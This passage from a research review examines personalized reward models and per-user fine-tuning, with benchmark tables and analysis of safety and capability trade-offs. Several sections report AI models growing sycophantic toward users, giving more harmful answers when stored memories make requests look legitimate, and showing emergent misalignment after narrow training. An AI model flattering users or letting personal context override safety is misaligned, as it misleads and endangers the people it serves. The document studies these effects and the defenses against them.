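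### Predicting scores but not choices

Individual feedback clearly helps with one task, which is predicting how a person uses a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a shared reward model and fits a straight line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_j\, r(x,y) + \beta_j$$

βⱼ is how generous person j is, and αⱼ measures how much their scores spread out. Using one line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100 on held-out scores. Giving each person their own αⱼ and βⱼ, both shrunk towards the average, lowered that error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points.

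The share of comparisons predicted correctly stayed at 68.34%. It could hardly have changed, because a line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, and all but one participant had a positive slope. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. Learning that Ruth rarely gives less than 70 helps predict her scores, but not which response she will prefer. These corrections could still matter for training methods that use the size of a reward, but they don't show that a system can choose better responses for her.

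### Positive results and their controls

Some methods do report better predictions of real choices. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, try to separate a person's stable traits from what they want in a particular conversation. Their model converts a user's past comparisons into vectors chosen from a set that all users share, then combines these with the current conversation. The table shows accuracy for new users in new conversations, with 95% intervals:

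| Data | Language model | Shared model | EpiPersona |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3 billion parameters | 56.6% ± 1.5 | 60.2% ± 1.8 |
| PRISM | 8 billion parameters | 57.1% ± 1.6 | 58.5% ± 1.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 3 billion parameters | 51.9% ± 5.3 | 59.6% ± 5.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8 billion parameters | 54.1% ± 5.4 | 57.5% ± 5.1 |

The gain on PRISM is clear with the smaller language model, at 3.7 points, but drops to 1.4 points with the larger one. The shared models also seem weak, since Raj's shared model reached 64.0% on new PRISM users, more than any version of EpiPersona, although the test sets differ. The EpiPersona paper reports no test with another user's vectors, so some of the gain could come from EpiPersona's extra trained components. In a related test, its benefits were especially apparent for users with few past comparisons, who provide the least individual information.

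P-GenRM, the reasoning reward model described earlier, comes closer to a full test. It beat a shared model when it had the user's own comparisons, but not when it had only similar users' comparisons. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned something individual, and it is probably the best evidence that a few comparisons can help. But the gap between the two conditions may partly reflect topics, as in the news experiment. The model also learned to rely on a user's own comparisons, so replacing them could worsen its predictions for reasons unrelated to taste. The gains over the shared model, 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM, are safer estimates of the benefit.

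FSPO's study with real people, as noted earlier, used neither control.

Personalized RewardBench uses questions from real users, but those users didn't choose between the responses. Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions, one per user, from an existing dataset that also lists what each person wanted from an answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair. When given the requirements, it picked the response that met them in 98–99% of pairs. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can infer someone's unstated requirements for one question, and those requirements may have little to do with the person's lasting tastes.

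User profiles built from people's earlier questions gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model and tested each in three subject areas. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, adding the profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases, by 2.1 points on average. With a three-billion-parameter model, it helped in only five of 15 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average. The comparison is imperfect because two of the five kinds received some user context even in the version labeled as having no profile. The tests also didn't include another user's profile for comparison.

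Ma and colleagues got better results from general reward models by training a planner to convert the profile into a list of likely requirements. With this list, the models were often more accurate than with no profile. But a planner can also improve accuracy by listing what most people asking that question would want. Running it with a stranger's profile would show how much of the improvement depends on using the person's own.

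### When a personal reward model picks worse responses

Better predictions on pairs don't guarantee better answers. Ma and colleagues had six general reward models each choose the best of 16 responses, and a language model then scored the choices against the user's requirements. The model that was least accurate on the benchmark's pairs made the second-best choices. Across the six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the choices was only 0.26, which could easily be chance.

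Personal reward models can fail at this task even when they look better on average. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a model write up to 30 versions of a text in a user's style and used a reward model to pick one. They trained one reward model on everybody's data and a separate one for each user. The data came from real people, but nobody judged the results, because quality was measured by how closely the wording matched what the user had written.

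On product reviews, the user-specific reward models picked worse texts than the shared one. Zhang and He explain such failures with a formula for the expected quality of the best-scoring text out of N:

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of quality among the candidates, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. At ρ = 0.4, choosing with the reward model gives 40% of the improvement that a perfect selector would give. If ρ is negative, generating more candidates makes the final choice worse.

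For product reviews, the average correlation was slightly higher with user-specific models than with the shared model, at 0.43 compared with 0.40. But for five of the 20 users, it was below 0.1 because their user-specific models gave nearly every text the same score. The shared model had no such failures. The experiment included only 20 users, chosen from those with the longest histories, and a new user like Ruth would provide far less data.

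These failures can't be the whole explanation, because the average of 0.43 includes those five users. A reward model may also have a high correlation because it predicts which prompts lead to good texts, which doesn't help it choose between texts for the same prompt. Correlations within a single prompt were often negative. On a task of writing titles for academic papers, they were negative for 46% of prompts with the shared model and 37% with user-specific models.

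Zhang and He reduced both problems by having each user-specific model predict a variance σ² as well as a mean score μ, using the loss

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where y is the true quality. When an example is hard to predict, the model can raise σ², which reduces that example's influence on μ. Across five tasks, the share of users with correlations below 0.1 fell from 15% to zero, and the share of prompts with negative correlations fell from 25% to 6%. With 30 candidates, the new models captured 51–84% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have achieved.

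User-specific reward models can therefore work when each person provides plenty of data. But the main experiments didn't include a shared model trained with the same loss, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from fitting individuals rather than from handling noise better.

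## When fitting a model to one user harms its general behaviour

A chatbot can learn Ruth's taste correctly and still give her worse answers. Suppose training on her ten comparisons makes its recipes shorter, as she wanted, but also makes its chili recipe leave out the warning that undercooked kidney beans are poisonous. None of her comparisons involved such a warning, so a test on her held-out choices would miss the change. Dong and colleagues call such losses in general abilities or safety the personalization tax.

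### How the damage arises

One cause is forgetting. The weights that training adjusts to suit Ruth also store unrelated skills, such as arithmetic. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting as

$$F = C(\pi_0) - C(\pi)$$

where C is a model's average score on benchmarks unrelated to the preference data, π₀ is the model before training and π is the model after it. Pooled training causes forgetting too. In *FocalPO* (2025), ordinary DPO lowered scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Personalization should therefore get the blame only for losses that a shared model would have avoided:

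$$\text{tax} = F(\text{personal}) - F(\text{shared})$$

Fitting a user's mistakes does further damage. At a flip rate of 0.15, there is an 80% chance that at least one of Ruth's ten answers is wrong. A model with millions of adjustable weights can fit all ten, and the adjustments that reproduce her mistakes also affect its answers to other prompts. Longer training can make this worse. *Aplaud* (2026), which fits low-rank corrections to individual users, reports that increasing training from five passes through the data to ten lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 76.9% on one task and from 65.4% to 64.3% on another.

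Reinforcement learning can also magnify whatever the fitted reward leaves out. It usually maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and the best possible result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ruth's fitted bonus for shortness was log 4. With β = 1, this bonus multiplies the odds of a shorter recipe against a longer one by 4. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The same factor favors a short recipe without the warning over a longer one with it, because the reward has no term for warnings. Estimating her taste for brevity more accurately would not fix this.

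Training a model on one task can change its behavior on others. For example, language models trained to write code with security flaws have also behaved harmfully in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering accuracy, performance on new users, and how much personalization harms general behaviour. The table shows held-out accuracy with the largest amount of training data they used for each dataset. Most of the models are based on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

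| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit TL;DR (hired labelers) | P-SOUPS (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Three of the user's comparisons in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Shared reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Shared model with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
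| Variational preference learning | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| User vectors trained with P-DPO's mixed loss | 88% | 68% | 86% |

The last method combines information from all users and needs a lot of data to work well. On P-SOUPS, it scored 55% with 1,000 training comparisons, far below the 74% that separate models scored, and outperformed them only with 10,000.

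Averages also don't show how well a model predicts the choices of people with unusual tastes. A majority vote matches the choices of one of the eight PersonalLLM users only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted 35% of that user's choices, user vectors 57% and a separate model 71%. For two of the other seven users, a separate model was slightly worse than the shared one.

Dong and colleagues then adapted models to new PersonalLLM users:

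| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Fine-tuning on the new user's comparisons made the model worse at predicting that user. GPO, which needs no fine-tuning, matched the 85% that separate models reached when trained on the full dataset. It also did better with new users than with existing ones, so the new users may have been easier to predict. These users were also simulated, and even 30 comparisons is three times as many as Ruth has given.

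### Losses in safety and reasoning

To measure the tax, the researchers used RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A reward model's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks that response higher. The researchers took a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it again.

| Further training | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Difficult chat |
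|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| TL;DR, shared model | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| PersonalLLM, shared model | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, shared model | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that personalization can reduce safety and reasoning by up to 20%. They found losses on the two simulated datasets and little change on TL;DR. But the separate models lost at most 10 points in safety and 7 in reasoning. The losses above 20 points came from the shared model on P-SOUPS and from the version with user IDs, which dropped to 70% in safety and 54% in reasoning.

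Training a separate model for each user harmed general behaviour less than training one shared model on the same data. Averaged over the four categories, the separate models scored 3 points higher than the shared model on TL;DR, 6 points higher on PersonalLLM and 13 points higher on P-SOUPS. The training labels caused the damage, and pooling them made it worse. A likely reason is that P-SOUPS users have opposite tastes, so their pooled labels look random. Training on random labels pushes reward gaps towards zero, and a slight error can then reverse the ranking.

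The damage also depended on what the models learned. On both simulated datasets, separate models became 15 points better at predicting their users, but safety fell by 4 points on PersonalLLM and 10 on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR their accuracy didn't improve, so they may have caused no harm only because they learned very little.

These results are narrow in scope. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the only real people in the data are the five TL;DR labelers. The researchers ran RewardBench on only three of the eight methods, and not on the models adapted with 30 to 300 comparisons. They also tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them. A chatbot's general behaviour might degrade less than its reward model's if a penalty keeps the chatbot close to the original, or more if training exploits the reward model's errors.

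### How far a narrow change spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how a trait learned in one subject appears in others. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that all showed one bad trait, such as unsafe medical advice. A judge model then counted how often the trait appeared in that subject and in subjects absent from training, such as home repairs. The two rates followed

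$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fit all five models and many training settings. Learning rate, training time and weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, so they reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first place.

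Changing which layers were trained did change the slope. When the researchers trained only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. The slope was lower for the last three layers in all ten pairs of subjects they tested for unsafe advice.

A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread. Suppose both lines have an intercept of −0.5:

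| Unsafe answers in the trained subject | In another subject, slope 0.63 | In another subject, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

In this example, training only late layers helps if the model has learned the trait well and makes things worse if it has learned it weakly. Real intercepts differ, but Mukherjee and colleagues also claim the benefit only for well-learned traits. Ten comparisons from Ruth would probably teach the model any trait only weakly.

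Models trained to be sycophantic in one subject were about as sycophantic in others, whichever layers the researchers trained. This matters for personalization because people often reward agreement, and both fine-tuned models in PRISM-X were more sycophantic than the base model. If Ruth's choices taught a chatbot to flatter her about her cooking, it might also flatter her about her tax return. However, Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to imitate answers written to show the trait. Nobody has measured this spread in a model fitted to one person's comparisons, where the signal is weaker and mixed with other tastes.

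### Adapters trained on one person's data

Direct tests of per-user adapters are scarce. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained a separate LoRA adapter on the chat history of each of 50 simulated users and compared it with retrieval, which finds relevant passages of the history and puts them in the prompt. One test used questions about things the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The adapters correctly identified these as unmentioned 8.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% for retrieval.

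The adapters had failed to gain factual accuracy rather than lost it, since the original model scored only 9.7% without any history. The retrieval system also had an instruction to say that a subject had not come up if it found nothing relevant. With a similar instruction, the adapters scored 53.3%, still far below retrieval. A model with Ruth's history trained into its weights can't easily check whether that history included a particular fact.

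Deng also tested how well the adapters predicted the star ratings in 50 real users' product reviews. The adapters got 31.5% right, compared with 59.5% for always guessing the most common rating. About a fifth of their outputs were fractions such as "4/5" or unrelated text, instead of whole numbers from 1 to 5. This suggests that 20 passes of training on one person's history had weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.

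Deng attributes the whole shortfall to invalid outputs, because allowing only the digits 1 to 5 raised reported accuracy to 100%. That figure can't be right, since repairing the invalid fifth of the outputs could raise accuracy to 52% at most, and no model predicts real people's ratings perfectly. The score may measure something other than correct predictions, or the answers may have leaked into the prompts. Smaller adapters and a KL penalty also brought the score to 100%, so these results show at best that both remedies restored valid output.

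### Profiles and memories in the prompt

Personalization can harm a model's general behaviour even when its weights don't change. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots harmless memories of a user's past conversations, then sent them harmful requests from existing safety benchmarks. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, covers ten simulated users and five memory systems, each of which retrieved three memories per request. The table shows the share of these requests that the chatbots answered harmfully.

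| Language model | No memories | Safest memory system | Least safe memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

Every memory system made every model less safe than it was without memories, by 16% to 244%. Mem0, which stores abstract summaries, was the safest system with four of the five models. Systems that keep detailed episodes were mostly less safe.

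Guo and colleagues explain the effect as intent legitimation, meaning that the memories make a harmful request look innocent. In their example, a chatbot that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires. The effect could instead occur because a longer prompt weakens safety training, whatever it contains. To separate the two explanations, the researchers added conversations on one theme, such as money worries or loneliness, to GPT-4o's memories. Harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme and sometimes fell for others, which supports intent legitimation.

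Without memories, 1,986 requests phrased to fit the user's life were about as risky as the ordinary ones, but with memories they produced many more harmful answers. The increase was largest for a simulated user who had lost close friends and relatives and relied on the chatbot for emotional support, and smallest for one who mostly discussed daily routines.

Personal information can also make answers more one-sided. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. On questions whose answers don't depend on who asks, such as math problems, a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. When asked for advice, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options judged useful for that user when it had no profile and 34% when it had one. Reversing the preference stated in a profile reversed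 the slant of 94.8% of responses.

A profile increased sycophancy much more than memories did, lowering the score by 2.08 points compared with 0.56 on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better. But the judge scored how far each response had moved from a general answer towards the user's preferences, so the measure may count some welcome adaptation as sycophancy. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain as welcome adaptation. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) likewise reports that a user's history can cause a model to make factual errors that reinforce the user's misconceptions.

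### Few parameters and a frozen base

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the shared model and fit only a few numbers to each user. If something goes wrong, the company can delete those numbers to restore the original behavior, but this doesn't make the behavior safe while they are in use. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the rank of the LoRA adapter barely affected how far unsafe advice spread, with slopes within 0.13 of those from training all the weights. They also cite an experiment in which a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible, caused broad misalignment when applied to a single layer.

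The number of parameters fitted to a user matters less than what those parameters can express. LoRe's weights are never negative and sum to one, so if every basis function scores a safe response above an unsafe one, the safe response gets the higher reward for every possible user. A company could check this for all users by testing each basis function separately, although the guarantee would cover only the pairs of responses it tested. Weights that can be negative don't provide this guarantee, because a user's data can reverse a basis function's ranking.

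### Staying close to the original model

The KL penalty in the earlier formula limits how much training can change a model. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), such a penalty removed about 95% of the misalignment that narrow training caused in general conversation. But it also made learning substantially harder when the task required the model to behave very differently from before.

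Under the formula with β = 1, Ruth's bonus raises the share of short recipes from 50% to 80% if the original model writes short and long ones equally often. If it writes short ones only 1% of the time, the same bonus raises their share to 4%. A strong penalty therefore does little harm to users who want something the model already does often, but a lot to users with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalization.

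*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound for fine-tuning that keeps the new weights within a distance ε of the old ones. The model's loss on the original safety data then rises by at most Lε, where L measures how sensitive that loss is to small changes in the weights. Nobody knows L in advance for a large model, so the theorem doesn't determine which ε is safe.

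*SafeLoRA* restricts the direction in which fine-tuning can change a model's weights. It takes the difference between the weights before and after safety training, and projects the new adapter onto that difference when the two are too dissimilar. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four small models in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. With a Llama model trained on science questions, the safest version cut harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy on the questions fell from 55% to 46%. With one Qwen model, the method lowered accuracy and made the answers slightly more harmful.

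### Mixing in other data

Training can also include examples of the behavior it should preserve. *In-Training Defenses* found that mixing in carefully selected safety data was the best defense overall, because it prevented misalignment without blocking the new task. This requires extra training in proportion to the number of added examples.

Chen, Shen and colleagues analyze this by adding λ times the loss on the preserved data to the loss on the new task. A larger λ protects the old behavior better. The bound on the harm to the new task is

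$$\lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\right)$$

where the sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets, D̂(x) is how often prompt x occurs in the preserved data, and μ̂ and μ_f are the answers that the preserved data and the new task call for. Mixing refusals of dangerous requests into Ruth's training would barely conflict with her taste in recipes. Mixing in long recipes would.

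The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to answer each prompt independently. A model that can adjust only eight weights for Ruth can't do that, so improving its answer to one prompt may worsen its answers to unrelated ones. The experiments also tested the theory less directly than the paper's title suggests, because the "safety" data were general instructions, such as summarization and reasoning tasks. The results therefore show how well a model keeps its old skills, not whether it refuses dangerous requests.

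### Limits that no user's data can override

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes bounded personalization, in which a model adapts style, tone and length freely, uses safeguards on sensitive topics, and keeps factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. The proposal is untested, and the boundary is hard to draw. Length counts as style, for example, but shortening the chili recipe removed a safety warning.

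One way to build such a limit is to cap the personal part of the reward. If it can change any response's score by at most c, it can't reverse the ranking of two responses whose shared scores differ by more than 2c. With c = 1, Ruth's feedback could change which of two good recipes ranks higher if their shared scores differ by 0.5, but it couldn't move a dangerous recipe above a good one that scores 3 points higher. This works only if the shared model already scores dangerous recipes much lower than good ones.

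Guo and colleagues tested a reminder for systems that put memories in the prompt. The system identifies memories that could make a request look legitimate, then tells the model not to use them as a justification. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 28–30% to 19–24%. With two of the three memory systems, the rate was lower than the 23% without any memories, so the reminder may make the model more cautious about everything. The reminder hardly affected how well these two systems answered questions about past conversations, but the third system's score fell by 19%.

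Wang, Wu and colleagues tried a similar step, in which the model first checks whether it needs the personal information. This mostly stopped irrelevant references to the user but reduced sycophancy much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 15 to 34 out of 100, compared with almost 100 without personal information.

### Testing each user's model

A company could also run the same safety and ability tests on every personalized model before using it. Each model would need about 430 prompts to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%. A test that wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless models would also produce 25,000 false alarms for every million harmless models tested. It would be more practical to test a sample of users' models, or the most extreme settings that the per-user parameters allow.

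Safety tests can give misleading results after fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, and it began to answer safety prompts with single letters. The automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, and measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%. A Llama model trained on math problems became safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend checking the coherence of the answers alongside any safety score.

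Measured safety also depends on when the model is tested. In the same experiments, safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the training data and recovered later. Few-shot adaptation usually involves brief training, so it may stop when safety is at its worst, although the models in these experiments learned from thousands of examples rather than ten comparisons.

### Where harm has and has not appeared

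Changing a model's weights has most clearly caused harm when the training was extreme: it used labels from simulated users with opposite tastes, many passes over one person's history, or answers written to be unsafe. Putting personal information in the prompt has caused harm under more ordinary conditions, with truthful memories and widely used models, although most of the users were simulated there too.

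Milder training has done less damage. Reward models trained on TL;DR labelers kept their safety and reasoning scores. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models with up to eight billion parameters, comparing each response's reward with the usual rewards for users with similar tastes. They report that the models maintained their performance on MMLU. But their method trains one model for groups of users and includes a KL penalty, and MMLU doesn't measure safety or sycophancy.

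Nobody seems to have fitted a chatbot to a few comparisons from one real person and then measured what it lost relative to one trained on everyone's comparisons. Running the pooled and individual models from PRISM-X on the same tests of safety, reasoning and factual accuracy would measure that loss directly.
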